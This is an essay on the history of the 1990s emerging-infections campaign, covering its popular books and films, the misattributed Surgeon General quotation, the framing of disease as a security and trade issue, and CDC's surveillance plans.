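People in North America have learned about emerging infections mainly from books, newspapers and films, according to the literary scholar Priscilla Wald, as summarised by Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown. The scientists behind the campaign wanted this publicity and helped create it. Speakers at the 1989 conference complained that support for their research had dwindled in the 1960s and 1970s, and Wald reports in *Contagious* (2008) that they kept asking how to alert the public and policymakers.

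### From the conference to the cinema

King names three science magazines that covered the conference, along with two newspaper reporters who mattered more: Lawrence Altman of *The New York Times* and Laurie Garrett of *Newsday*. Garrett had already reported on the swine flu programme of 1976, which responded to a false alarm, and on the real disaster of AIDS in Africa and the United States. Both published articles about the conference in May 1989.

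Richard Preston found a much larger audience. According to *In the Danger Zone*, an October 1994 profile in the Los Angeles Times, he had written books about astronomers and steelworkers, and had heard scientists describe AIDS as the tip of the iceberg. Virologists then reminded him of a form of Ebola virus that had killed laboratory monkeys in Reston, Virginia, in 1989 but had proved harmless to people. Wald says Lederberg leaked the story to Preston. Preston's first call made the Army's infectious disease institute nervous, but its staff had received little attention for their work at Reston, and they let him interview three of the people involved. Later they let him into one of their high-security laboratories.

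His frightening article, "Crisis in the Hot Zone", appeared in *The New Yorker* in October 1992, the same month as the IOM's report. King notes that Preston ended it by telling readers that the IOM's committee considered Reston a "classic example" of disease emergence, and that he also went through its recommendations.

Preston also asked Morse whether an emerging virus could wipe out humanity. Morse found this hard to imagine, because people differ so much genetically. But he speculated about a cross between AIDS and influenza, an HIV that spread through the air. He said that if it killed one person in three, as the Black Death had, the breakdown of society could make it "almost a species-threatening event". Malcolm Gladwell, who reviewed Preston's and Garrett's books for The New Republic in July 1995, thought such a virus very hard to imagine. He cited an argument by Howard Temin, the Nobel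 laureate who had pressed Morse for a definition, that HIV could probably not become airborne and stay lethal. HIV is so dangerous because it attacks particular cells of the immune system, and a version that attacked the cells of the airways instead might be no worse than a cold.

Much of the apocalyptic tone came from the scientists themselves, although Morse was more moderate than some others. Lederberg had told the 1989 conference that a new virus could leave only a few percent of people alive. Karl Johnson, one of the discoverers of Ebola, told Preston that a virus was more likely to kill 90 percent of humanity than all of it.

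Random House paid Preston about $350,000 to turn the article into a book. Garrett, who was researching her own book at the Harvard School of Public Health, heard about his contract and worked faster so that the two books would come out together. *The Hot Zone* and *The Coming Plague* both appeared in 1994. Critics often reviewed them together and praised Garrett's as the more substantial. Her 750-page book reached what King calls an "improbably large audience". By July 1995 *The Hot Zone* had spent 37 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list.

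Hollywood studios competed over the story too. Twentieth Century Fox paid $100,000 for an option on Preston's article, while Warner Bros. developed a rival film from an original script. Fox's project collapsed, and Warner's became *Outbreak* (1995), in which an imported monkey brings an Ebola-like virus from Zaire to a small California town. The film opens with a quotation from Lederberg, who calls viruses "the single biggest threat to man's continued dominance on the planet".

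Gladwell credited *The Hot Zone* with both the making of *Outbreak* and the intense coverage of an Ebola outbreak in Kikwit, Zaire, that spring. His claim about the coverage is plausible, but Warner's film was in development before the book came out, so Preston's article is more likely than the book to have influenced the film.

In 1996 the message reached doctors through their own journals. The editors of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), the *Western Journal of Medicine* and the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association persuaded 36 journals in 21 countries to take part in a joint "theme issue". Doctors were in one way a more useful audience than filmgoers, because disease surveillance depended on them to report unusual cases.

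In a lead editorial for JAMA, Lederberg wrote that "we have never been more vulnerable". Garrett's book quotes him as saying that people were in most respects worse off than a century earlier. Gladwell objected that the average American a century earlier lived only into his forties, and Lederberg's own figures showed how far deaths from infection had fallen since then. Lederberg presumably meant that crowding and air travel had left people more exposed to a new epidemic, which is a reasonable argument, but most readers would have taken him to mean something broader and false.

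### The Surgeon General's quotation

The campaigners also wanted an example of official complacency, and they found one in William Stewart, Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969. Many writers have quoted him as saying that medicine had won its war against pestilence and could "close the book on infectious diseases". In *Dr. William H. Stewart*, a letter to a medical journal, the physician Brad Spellberg (2008) pointed out that sources gave different dates for the remark. He then worked with Bonnie Taylor-Blake of the University of North Carolina to trace its origin.

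For *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013) searched ten databases of newspapers, journals, books and congressional records, including LexisNexis, JSTOR, PubMed and Google Books. They also reviewed Stewart's testimony to Congress from 1966 to 1970. They found no source for the quotation, and nothing published before May 1989 that linked Stewart to the belief that infection no longer mattered much. The earliest links were in Altman's and Garrett's articles about the conference, which Stewart had not attended.

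Altman reported that someone at the meeting had mentioned a speech by Stewart. Three weeks later Garrett put the famous words in quotation marks. The details kept changing as others repeated the story, first *Business Week* in 1991 and then Morse and Garrett, who each included a version in a book chapter the following year.

| Published | Writer or magazine | Supposed occasion | What Stewart supposedly said |
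|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | Altman | A speech in 1969 | Scientists had probed most frontiers of knowledge about infection |
| May 1989 | Garrett | An address to Congress in 1969 | It was time to "close the book" |
| 1991 | *Business Week* | 1969, no place given | Science had won the war on microbes |
| 1992 | Morse | A speech at Johns Hopkins University in 1969 | Infection was now of marginal interest in the United States |
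| 1992 | Garrett | An address to Congress in the 1960s | It was time to "close the book" |
| 1994 | Garrett, in *The Coming Plague* | A meeting of state health officers in 1967 | The same, but without quotation marks |

Garrett's 1994 version cited a speech whose text survives. In it, Stewart told the state health officers that "warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field" and that they must not lose sight of their traditional duties.

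Morse cited a personal communication from someone who had not heard the speech at Johns Hopkins but knew of it from others. Wald notes that D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, told much the same story in his chapter of *Emerging Viruses*. Henderson may have been Morse's informant, though Spellberg and Taylor-Blake do not say who it was. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake asked the archivists at Johns Hopkins to look for the speech. The archivists found none from 1969, but they found one that Stewart gave on 18 September 1968 at the dedication of a new building for the school of public health.

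In this speech Stewart said that the use of microbiology had "just about caught up with the frontiers of public need", and that health could no longer be measured on the scale of microbiology. He also said that gaps remained and that "maintenance of a vigilant effort will always be required". Altman's line about the frontiers of knowledge looks like a distorted memory of the remark about public need, without the warning about gaps and vigilance.

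A database search cannot rule out that Stewart said it in a comment nobody wrote down. Before he died in 2008, the Public Health Service's historians asked him whether he had said it, and he could not remember. But there is little reason to think he did, since the 1968 speech and twenty years of retelling explain the quotation well enough.

Spellberg and Taylor-Blake conclude that the view was nevertheless pervasive in medicine from as early as 1948 until the mid-1980s, and they cite Macfarlane Burnet and the physician Robert Petersdorf, among others. Five of their seven references come from that period, and the other two date from 2001 and 2008, after the campaign had made complacency a familiar theme. Garrett and Morse were therefore roughly right about medical opinion, although they misattributed the quotation.

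Medical journals rejected the paper for years. *On a medical misattribution* (O'Toole, 2013) reproduces a message in which Taylor-Blake recalls that reviewers asked more than once what difference it made whether Stewart had said it. It affects what people learn from the episode. Stewart saw that infection now killed far fewer Americans than chronic disease did, and he shifted attention toward chronic disease while asking for continued vigilance about infection. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake think it would have been irresponsible to do otherwise. If he had declared victory instead, the lesson would be that officials should not be arrogant. But a sensible official could easily do what Stewart did today, and telling officials to be humble would not prevent it.

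The false quotation also supported a false explanation of the budget. *Business Week* followed it by saying that funding for infectious disease research grew by only 20 percent from 1970 to 1975, while the NIH budget more than doubled. Those figures are close to NIH's own. But Stewart had left office in 1969, and much of the gap came from President Nixon's spending on cancer.

The correction has had limited success. *The Lancet* had repeated the line in Stewart's obituary. During the Covid pandemic, Taylor-Blake was still telling people on social media that Stewart never said it, according to Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research.

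### The standard outbreak story

Wald argues that science writing, journalism and fiction about emerging infections share a plot, which she calls the "outbreak narrative". It begins when someone identifies a new infection, usually in a poor and remote place. The infection travels along trade and air routes towards a rich country. Epidemiologists trace it, identify the microbe and contain the outbreak, and humanity survives with a renewed sense of itself.

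Berton Roueché began writing medical detective stories for *The New Yorker* in the late 1940s, decades before the campaign. Alexander Langmuir, who ran CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service, saw that they could help him recruit and even train its officers. In 1967 he wrote an introduction to a collection of them, praising their "attention-winning pattern" of a single patient, a puzzle about the source, and a solution. So when virologists told Preston about Reston, they were helping a writer tell the kind of story that CDC had found useful decades before.

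Haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola suit this plot because they kill within weeks and investigators can follow each chain of infection. HIV spreads silently for years and nobody contained it, so it does not fit. That may be why Preston and the makers of *Outbreak* centred their stories on a rare virus and left AIDS in the background, although AIDS had made people take the subject seriously.

Wald's main complaint is that writers who start with an outbreak tend to treat the poverty of the place as background, and omit the colonial history and economic policies that helped to produce it. They also tend to show disease moving in one direction, from Africa or Asia to the West. In practice, an infection that has long been common in a poor region is said to "emerge" only when it reaches, or threatens to reach, a rich one. Wald considers Garrett a conscientious reporter whose analysis does discuss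 social causes, but argues that her language undermines this analysis. For instance, Garrett writes of cities "arising" and forests "being destroyed", as if nobody were responsible.

In Wald's view, the same thing happened to the main idea of the 1989 conference. The participants had argued that human activity causes diseases to emerge and that people would have to change how they develop land and trade. But scientists also wrote about a war against microbes, and journalists and film-makers took up the metaphor, which shifts the blame from human activity to the microbes. *COVID-19 and the Outbreak Narrative* (Wald and Weed, 2020), an interview from early in the Covid pandemic, contrasts this story with a different approach to health. At a conference in Alma-Ata in 1978, 134 countries agreed to work towards primary health care for everyone by 2000. Clinics and better nutrition can stop an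 outbreak from growing, but they don't make exciting films.

Much of this is true, though Wald is perhaps too easy on the scientists. The IOM's committee had asked above all for better detection of outbreaks, to protect Americans, and Preston's heroes were laboratory scientists and disease investigators who did just that. *The Hot Zone* was an excellent advertisement for those requests. Such a story had no place for Morse's "microbial impact assessments" for dams and farms, or for care for the poor, which the committee had not made central either.

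Wald's evidence comes mostly from texts, so we can learn more from it about what people read and watched than about what they came to believe. She does give some examples of harm. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, newspapers told the story through "superspreaders", and Singapore's health minister said publicly that a young flight attendant had "infected the whole lot of us". The woman had lost both her parents to the disease. But Wald also thinks the familiar story helped with SARS, because epidemiologists and reporters quickly recognised what kind of event they were dealing with.

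### Gains and costs

Gladwell thought *The Hot Zone* was a good thriller but distrusted its science. Preston opened the book at Kitum Cave, on the border of Kenya and Uganda, and returned there in a protective suit for the climax, as though Ebola had originated in the cave. He found nothing there. Two of the three known Ebola outbreaks among people had begun hundreds of miles away in Zaire, and the third in the grasslands of southern Sudan. Preston also wrote that the Sudan strain might have spread to Cairo, New York and everywhere else, and that nobody knew why it had not. Gladwell replied that it clearly had not spread because Ebola kills people too quickly for them to infect many others. He concluded that the virus could cause outbreaks but not epidemics.

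The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 proved Gladwell wrong. It killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa and spread through several capital cities. He had relied on the old rule that deadly germs die out on their own, but relatives and nurses catch Ebola from the fluids of dying patients and from dead bodies. Preston still exaggerated when he described a virus sweeping the whole planet, but he was right that the early outbreaks gave little assurance about later ones.

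Gladwell's argument about priorities was stronger. By 1995 Ebola had killed no more than several hundred people in the two decades since its discovery, and he thought it safe to say that diarrhoea had killed more people in Kikwit that spring than Ebola had. He also pointed out that antibiotic resistance, which he considered a serious threat, had little to do with rainforests. It came from careless infection control in hospitals, too many prescriptions and a drug industry that had stopped developing new classes of antibiotic.

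These books also offered few remedies. Gladwell counted about 25 pages on solutions in Garrett's book, after some 600 of description, and found that Preston said little about how to prevent or treat Ebola. This was a weakness for anyone who wanted Congress to fund something, but it mattered less because the IOM had already published a list of requests, which officials could point to when a frightened public asked what they were doing.

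It is hard to tell how much the publicity changed opinion or budgets. The best evidence is about attention, and people who bought a book about a terrifying virus did not necessarily want to pay for laboratories. Besides the sales figures, King reports that Preston and Garrett kept emerging diseases on front pages throughout the 1990s, and that in 1999 *American Scientist* put both *The Hot Zone* and Morse's *Emerging Viruses* on a list of about 100 books that had shaped a century of science. He calls the two journalists "essential" to the campaign, and Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown agree that popular media helped the idea to spread. King's study does not cover exactly why the idea appealed to so many people.

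The dates suggest that the best-sellers did not start the new programmes. *The Hot Zone* came out later in 1994 than CDC's plan for emerging infections, and only a few months before CDC launched its journal in January 1995. Preston's magazine article was early enough to have had an influence, but so was the IOM's report, which came out the same month. WHO set up a division for emerging diseases in 1995, the year of both *Outbreak* and the Kikwit epidemic, so it is hard to separate the effect of the film from that of the deaths. Publicity most likely made it easier for officials to win money for plans they already had, though this is an inference from timing.

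The attention also failed to secure lasting preparation. Robin Marantz Henig, a journalist whose book on emerging viruses came out a year before Preston's and Garrett's, returned to the subject in National Geographic during the Covid pandemic. She listed the best-sellers that had described the same scenarios and the same lack of readiness, and asked why none of it had been enough.

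## Infectious disease as a matter of security and trade

By 1995 the campaigners had the public's attention and a list of requests, but the health agencies that would have to carry them out were short of money. That year a federal working group found that lack of funds had "crippled" national disease surveillance, according to *Feds*, a Relias Media article for hospital infection staff. Many cases of the diseases on the official list went unreported. In a large city, hundreds of people might catch an unlisted disease before anyone noticed the outbreak. James Hughes of CDC said his agency could start nothing new until the budget was settled.

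The campaigners began to argue that infection abroad threatened American security and commerce as well as American health. King calls this a "shrewd political ploy" because it let them seek money through the Department of Defense at a time when politicians had repeatedly cut public health budgets. The approach also made practical sense because the military ran the best American laboratories and surveillance teams overseas.

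The connection between disease and national interest was old. In 1851 twelve European states held the first of 14 International Sanitary Conferences, largely because each country's quarantines were obstructing the others' trade. *Germs, Norms and Power* (Fidler, 2004) describes two traditional fears: that disease will arrive from abroad, and that other countries' health measures will interrupt commerce. In the 1990s American officials added the fears that an enemy might use germs as weapons and that an epidemic might destabilise a country that mattered to the United States. They treated both as matters of national security.

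In 1978 President Carter tried to give health a larger place in foreign policy, mainly by appealing to a human right to health. The next two administrations showed little interest. Fidler writes that Clinton's officials were not hostile to the idea of a right to health, but they left it out of their case and appealed to American interests instead.

### The working group and the directive

The White House's National Science and Technology Council convened the working group on 14 December 1994 under CDC's director, David Satcher. Officials from the Departments of State and Defense helped lead its sub-groups, according to the White House's foreword to the group's report. The health agencies therefore wrote the report with the departments whose support they wanted.

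The White House published the result, *Global Microbial Threats in the 1990s*, in September 1995. The group argued that controlling outbreaks abroad would keep them out of the United States, save money and promote stability in poor countries. It calculated that the country recovered its $32 million investment in smallpox eradication every 26 days, a saving of about $450 million a year. It also argued that a surveillance network would help in a terrorist attack, citing the release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway that March. This was a poor example, because nerve gas acts within minutes and people would notice an attack without a disease reporting system.

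On AIDS, the group went further than the IOM's committee, which had not said whether global surveillance would have helped. It wrote that such a system in the 1970s might have identified the disease before it became established in the United States, and noted that African doctors had apparently seen cases of "slim disease" as early as 1962. Surveillance might have caught the disease that early, but someone would have had to distinguish a slow wasting illness from the many others in places with few laboratories.

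The most useful chapter of the White House report dealt with legal powers. CDC had no direct authority to support health programmes abroad, so it could not receive appropriations for surveillance there, except for AIDS. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid, had the authority but had already cut its health programmes substantially. The Department of Defense had laboratories in Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Peru and Thailand that could each investigate outbreaks and diagnose disease. According to the report, however, no agency had the authority to lead the American response to an outbreak unless it was part of a wider disaster. Military expertise also had gaps, and according to a later chapter, few Americans knew enough about plague to help during India's then-recent outbreak.

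On 12 June 1996 Vice President Gore announced a presidential directive that changed several of these roles. The changes in the table come from the White House fact sheet on the directive, *Addressing the Threat of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (1996).

| Agency | Position in 1995 | Change in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Led disease control at home, with no direct authority for programmes abroad | A clearer mandate for surveillance and outbreak investigations overseas |
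| Department of Defense | Studied diseases that threatened troops or host countries | A wider mission that included global surveillance, training and response |
| USAID | Led American work on international health, on a shrinking budget | Continued work on "root causes" through its existing aid |
| NIH | Funded research and training | Leadership of research on new tools, especially against drug resistance |
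| Department of State | Coordinated international policy | Negotiation of agreements with other countries on surveillance |
| National Security Council | No listed role | A check that new border health measures supported counterterrorism |

CDC gained much of what it needed, at least on paper, and became co-chair of a standing task force that had to report to the president every year. But the fact sheet did not mention any sum of money. The directive also left the causes of emergence largely to USAID, which had been cutting its health work. Those causes had been Morse's main concern in 1989, and they were the part of the campaign that gained least.

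Officials cited a 22 percent rise in the American death rate from infections other than AIDS between 1980 and 1992 as evidence that the danger was growing. Washer (2010), in *EID, Security and Global Poverty*, gives a rise of 58 percent for all infections and attributes it largely to respiratory infections in people over 65, with AIDS the main exception. Together the figures suggest that AIDS accounted for more than half of the increase and respiratory disease in old people for much of the rest. The trend was real, but it was weak evidence for the danger the directive emphasised, which was a microbe arriving by plane from a distant country.

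### The commercial argument

Laurie Garrett's article "The Return of Infectious Disease" brought the subject to foreign policy readers when it appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1996, five months before the directive. In a passage that King quotes, she wrote that postwar health planning had depended on "geographic sequestration", and that diseases could no longer be expected to stay where they began. King considers the article one of the two most important texts in the effort to win over security experts.

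The other was *America's Vital Interest in Global Health*, which the IOM published in 1997. Three of the people who wrote it, including the co-chair, had served on the 1992 committee. The report acknowledged Americans' tradition of humanitarian concern but put as much weight on "enlightened self-interest". King identifies three main arguments in it. Better surveillance abroad would protect Americans at home. Research abroad would produce vaccines that American scientists could not test at home, where diseases such as malaria and cholera were too rare for a statistically useful trial. Healthier countries would also be better customers for the United States.

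American and European companies made 75 percent of the drugs exported to developing countries, but had little reason to develop products for people who could not pay. The authors proposed tiered prices, under which poor countries would buy vaccines at close to the cost of production and manufacturers would gain from larger volumes. They also wanted governments to align their safety rules and protect patents. Training foreign doctors in Western methods, they said, would help American companies sell medical products overseas.

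Tiered pricing can get vaccines to people who would otherwise go without, and companies will take part only if they do not lose money. But this commercial argument works best for health problems with a product to sell. It is weaker for clean water and drains, which also prevent cholera but do much less to increase a drug company's exports.

Trade also gave governments a reason to hide outbreaks. The working group had acknowledged in 1995 that countries might withhold information for fear of losing trade, tourism and prestige. American officials usually heard about major outbreaks anyway, often because a foreign doctor or laboratory wanted help from a country known for its technical expertise. A system that depended on openness needed to offer something to the countries that reported outbreaks, but an argument based on American interests was little help in deciding what.

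Congress was slow to respond. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the 1997–98 Congress, one senator said that a search of the previous ten years had found only one hearing on infectious disease from a global perspective. But the new language was already in use by then, and the same senator credited a colleague with pointing out that the subject was an economic and national security issue.

### The intelligence estimate and AIDS

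In January 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the joint judgments of the American intelligence agencies, published *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000). The unclassified estimate called infection a "nontraditional threat" that would endanger American citizens and troops and worsen instability in important regions over the next twenty years. But it described the threat inside the United States as "relatively modest" compared with non-infectious disease, although annual deaths from infection had nearly doubled since 1980 to about 170,000. It also warned that global disease figures were good only for showing broad trends.

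The National Intelligence Estimate *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* compared three possible futures. In the most optimistic, from a 1996 study for the World Bank and WHO, infection would fall from 34 percent of the world's disease burden in 1990 to 15 percent in 2020. The estimate rated this the least likely. Unexpectedly, the pessimists had no projections of their own and generally used the optimists' model, so a worst case had to be assembled for the estimate. It settled on a middle course in which the threat, particularly from AIDS, would worsen for about a decade and then slowly ease. This was a good forecast for AIDS, since annual deaths peaked in the mid-2000s.

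The link to security was less certain. Noah and Fidas called the relationship between disease and political instability "indirect but real", and relied on a study that found a strong correlation between infant mortality and instability. But they used infant mortality as a measure of the general quality of life, and poverty or bad government could cause both the deaths and the unrest. AIDS also kills mostly adults, so the correlation may not apply to it.

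On 10 January 2000, Gore told the United Nations Security Council that AIDS was "a security threat of the greatest magnitude", according to California Healthline's *GORE*. On 30 April, Gellman (2000) reported in *AIDS Is Declared Threat to Security*, on the front page of *The Washington Post*, that the Clinton administration had "formally designated" the disease a threat to national security. Many later accounts repeat this, including King's, which cites Gellman.

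The White House denied it the next day. Its press secretary said there had been "no formal designation" and that the members of the National Security Council had not voted on one (*Press Briefing by Joe Lockhart*, 2000). He had some reason to play the story down, because Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, had laughed at the idea on television and suggested that the president was courting "certain groups". There was a gay rights march in Washington that weekend. But Gellman's article quotes no order or decision from that week either. It describes a gradual change, in which the council had taken charge of a review and an interagency group had been meeting since February. Lockhart also said the council had employed health staff for about two years.

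The change brought attention more quickly than money. CBS News' *AIDS Deemed National Security Threat* (2000) reported that the new status came with no additional funding. The administration had separately asked Congress to double spending on AIDS overseas, to $254 million by Gellman's figure. Gore's national security adviser, Leon Fuerth, admitted this was inadequate, and the United Nations estimated that prevention in Africa alone would cost nearly $2 billion. The health officials were also new to national security work, and one early meeting started late because its co-chair, the head of the White House AIDS office, could not find the Situation Room.

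Security and trade interests now conflicted. American trade officials had been defending drug patents, and South Africa was on a list of countries that might face sanctions because of a law that threatened those patents. After some resistance, the trade representative agreed in principle to allow cheaper access to AIDS drugs. Activists had disrupted the launch of Gore's presidential campaign the previous June, and several senior officials told Gellman that this pressure had sped up the response. The security argument may also have helped, since it had brought AIDS to the attention of officials who outranked the trade office.

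### King's "emerging diseases worldview"

King calls the beliefs these documents share the "emerging diseases worldview". This worldview explains why epidemics happen, who is to blame for neglecting them and what experts should do, and its adherents expect the explanation to hold everywhere. King compares it with the public health of the European empires and finds both continuity and change.

Colonial doctors tried to keep populations apart with quarantine, guarded borders and separate settlements. American officials in the 1990s still saw other countries as the source of infection, but accepted that air travel had made physical barriers useless. They proposed what King calls "informational cordons", in which laboratories and clinics everywhere would report to a network so that experts could act on an outbreak before it spread to the United States. CDC would supply much of the technology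 and training. Health agencies had traditionally collected information about particular outbreaks or groups of people, but this network would monitor the whole world continuously.

King finds a similar change in the remedies. Colonial officials hoped to convert people from local medicine to Western medicine. Writers on emerging infections in the 1990s took the superiority of Western medicine for granted and wanted poor countries to join a system of exchange, in which they would provide data, learn laboratory methods and buy drugs. He thinks this left little room for social remedies such as the primary health care that governments had promised at Alma-Ata in 1978.

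His account explains well why the security and trade arguments fitted together so easily. In both, the health of foreigners mattered because of its effects on Americans. It is less informative about what happened in practice, because he worked from reports and plans. He accepts that other countries would resist or adapt these, and Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown give an example of adaptation. African scientists came to describe Ebola and Lassa fever as emerging diseases because they endangered local populations, with no reference to the United States.

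King may also have been too quick to treat some of the fears as obsessions. He cited West Nile virus as an example of Americans' fascination with African germs despite few American cases. The United States had only 149 cases from 1999 to 2001, with 18 deaths, but he reported in a footnote that the 2002 count had reached 1,852 cases and 89 deaths by the time he submitted the paper. The virus was still a minor cause of death, but it had spread much as the campaigners had warned.

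### Objections and replies

Paul Farmer complained that the idea of emergence neglected inequality, and his complaint applies especially when emerging infections are presented as a security threat. Officials often described an infected passenger stepping off an aircraft, and the 1996 fact sheet noted that most American cities were within 36 hours' flight of anywhere in the world. Farmer replied, in a passage that Washer quotes, that such transmission was real but rare, and that the usual victim belonged to "a family that will never board a plane to any destination".

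The disagreement affects what a government should do, as the return of tuberculosis to New York in the 1980s shows. The White House working group blamed falling expenditure on disease control and the decision in 1986 to stop tracking drug-resistant cases, which would make more surveillance the remedy. Washer blames the city's cuts to fire services in poor, overcrowded districts between 1969 and 1976. Fires and abandonment destroyed hundreds of thousands of homes and displaced about 600,000 poor people. Crowding got worse where they resettled, and health workers could no longer trace contacts or make sure patients finished their treatment. If Washer is right, stable housing would have done more to prevent the outbreak than counting cases, though counting would have helped.

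Washer goes too far when he calls the outbreak a direct consequence of housing policy, because HIV, which makes people much more likely to develop tuberculosis, was spreading in the same districts. Still, he accounts for the living conditions that made poor people ill, which the official explanation left out. The security argument gave officials stronger reasons to look for infection among the poor than to change those conditions.

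Weir and Mykhalovskiy objected that emerging diseases drew money away from endemic ones. According to Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown, this worsened existing shortages of medical funding in poorer countries. Noah and Fidas report that in 1998 diarrhoeal diseases killed 2.2 million people and measles about 900,000, mostly children in poor countries. Neither posed much danger to American security. They put all international health aid to low- and middle-income countries at only $2–3 billion a year, about one percent of what those countries spent on health.

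The usual reply is that the money would not otherwise have existed. Scholars quoted by Alves Duarte da Silva and Skotnes-Brown call the concept "immensely successful" at attracting resources for research on diseases that threaten rich and poor countries alike. The reply is plausible for the military laboratories, because the Department of Defense is unlikely to have spent its money for surveillance in Kenya on treating diarrhoea instead. It is less convincing for aid agencies and research institutes, which had fixed budgets and could choose which diseases to work on. Nobody in this debate seems to have measured how much money moved from one disease to another.

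AIDS is the best example in favour of treating disease as a security matter. It counted as an emerging infection, but it was also killing over two million people a year, nearly all in poor countries. In 2003 President Bush announced an emergency plan for AIDS relief worth $15 billion over five years, which his administration justified partly on security grounds. Washer reports that 970,000 people gained access to treatment through the plan, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 before. If the security argument produced even a small part of this, it saved many lives. But evangelical Christians and African-American groups had also lobbied for the plan, and Bush called it "a work of mercy". The security argument probably helped make the spending acceptable to people who would have rejected an appeal to charity alone.

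### Whose risks counted, and who gained control

Under the security argument, a disease's priority depended on its effect on the United States. A microbe that might reach Chicago came ahead of one that killed more people but stayed in Malawi, and among poor countries, the strategically important ones came first. The security threat was also easy to exaggerate. The Globalist's *The Infectious Search for a New Villain* noted that a Washington think tank with close ties to the defence establishment had called a fairly confined outbreak of West Nile fever "a threat to U.S. security". It added that cynics might suspect the security agencies of looking for a new enemy to protect their Cold War budgets.

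Predictions of state collapse were another weakness. Washer finds "several leaps of unsubstantiated argument" between AIDS in Africa and the safety of Americans at home, and cites one forecast that AIDS and tuberculosis might reduce South Africa to anarchy within five to twenty years. South Africa did not fall into anarchy, and Botswana, where a quarter of adults had HIV in 2000, remained a stable democracy. These outcomes are not quite a fair test of the predictions, because treatment arrived in time to prevent some of the damage. Even so, a health programme justified by the danger of state failure may be harder to defend once the states survive.

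People outside the United States could see that their own priorities did not come first. When many families in northern Nigeria refused polio vaccine in the early 2000s, the best-known reason was a rumour that it caused infertility. Some families also asked why foreigners gave them polio vaccine for free when they had to pay for medicine against malaria, which they saw as the greater danger to their children. Polio was not an emerging infection, but the campaign against it depended on the same kind of local cooperation that a global surveillance network would need.

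Control moved towards departments with little experience of medicine. Washer warns that security language can shift the response to disease from civilian relief to military, immigration and intelligence services, which have the power to override civil liberties. He also warns that it can increase the stigma attached to patients. The 1996 directive had begun this shift modestly by widening the military's mission and giving the National Security Council a say in border health rules. Fidler writes that the anthrax letters of 2001 sped up the merging of public health with national security. CDC kept an important role and had gained legal powers it badly needed, but it did not control the largest new programme, Bush's AIDS programme. That money went through the State Department and American embassies, and the rules reserved a third of the prevention funds for promoting abstinence until marriage.

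## Surveillance programmes and the money behind them

The campaigners mostly asked CDC to do surveillance, which had little funding at the time. In 1992 the American public health system spent about $74.5 million on surveillance of all infectious diseases, or roughly 29 cents per person. Lederberg, who gives this figure in *Summary and Assessment*, got it informally from Michael Osterholm, Minnesota's state epidemiologist, so it is only an estimate.

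Most of the federal share was tied to particular diseases. CDC's *Addressing Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (1994) reports that states received more than $40 million in federal money for surveillance, and that over 95 percent of it was for tuberculosis, HIV, other sexually transmitted diseases and a few vaccine-preventable diseases. That left about $2 million for all other infections across the fifty states. Twelve states had no professional post for tracking diseases spread by food and water. The federal government gave states no money to run the national list of notifiable diseases.

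Legislators like to fund work on a named disease because they can see what they are buying, but this left surveillance fragmented. At the end of the 1990s, Lederberg still counted 50 to 60 separate surveillance systems, which had grown up in response to different crises and laws.

Berkelman, Bryan and colleagues (1994) called the surveillance system "a crumbling foundation" in *Infectious disease surveillance*, published in *Science* that April. Osterholm was one of the five authors. Three of the others, Ruth Berkelman, Ralph Bryan and James Hughes, also led the work on CDC's plan for emerging infections, which came out the same year. So the people who documented the weakness were largely the people asking for money to fix it. This is a reason for some caution about how they described the problem, but less about their numbers, since anyone could check how many posts a state health department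 had.

### CDC's plan of 1994

CDC began drafting its plan in December 1992, two months after the IOM released its report. It consulted infectious disease experts in Atlanta the following March, and state epidemiologists, laboratory directors and veterinarians in Minneapolis in June. It then sent drafts to medical and scientific societies. By the time the plan was published, it had supporters in every state, many of whom worked for departments that stood to receive the money.

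The plan had four goals. The first was surveillance, to detect and investigate new infections and monitor the conditions that produce them. The second was applied research, which mostly meant having laboratory scientists and epidemiologists work together on practical questions, such as whether advice on cooking meat reduces food poisoning. The third was prevention and control, through better information for doctors and the public. The fourth was infrastructure, meaning the staff, laboratories and training that the other three needed.

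CDC admitted that most of the proposed activities needed extra money and staff, so it chose a short list of priorities for 1994 to 1996 and promised to do the rest in stages. Congress could start with a few million dollars and see results before paying for more. Several priorities came more or less directly from the IOM's requests, including reviving the research grants that had ended in 1973.

CDC met many of these first targets. The evidence comes from a fact sheet by the federal health department, HHS (1998), and from *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (1999) and *Global Health* (2001), two reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

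| Priority for 1994–96 | Later position |
|---|---|
| Stronger reporting of notifiable diseases by states | Grants to 21 states and New York City in 1997 |
| Two "sentinel" networks of doctors | Three networks by 1996 |
| Four regional centres for emerging infections | Seven by 1997 |
| A fellowship for public health laboratory scientists | 18 fellows trained by early 1998 |
| Better ways to inform health professionals | A journal with about 20,000 subscribers in 1998 |
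| Four linked sites to watch for infections abroad | Global surveillance for emerging infections still weak in 2001 |

The sentinel networks were an inexpensive way to hear about unusual illness early. The first linked 11 hospital emergency departments, and the second linked more than 500 infectious disease specialists. The third linked 22 travel clinics in six countries, whose patients might bring home a new infection.

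CDC had also tied its plan to President Clinton's health care reform, mentioning it repeatedly in the text. The reform failed in Congress in 1994, but the plan survived, probably because its first steps were small and people could support them whatever their views on health insurance.

CDC's economic case had the same weakness as the IOM committee's. CDC assumed that preventing infections costs far less than reacting to them, and estimated that infectious disease cost the United States more than $120 billion a year. But much of that came from common illnesses such as influenza and stomach infections, which a system for detecting new diseases would do little to prevent.

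### From a sick patient to an alert

Most American disease surveillance is passive, meaning health departments wait for doctors and laboratories to report cases. A sick patient sees a doctor, who orders a test, and a laboratory identifies the microbe. The doctor or laboratory reports the case to the local health department, which checks the details and passes them to the state. The state looks for clusters and sends its figures to CDC. Each state decides which diseases its doctors must report.

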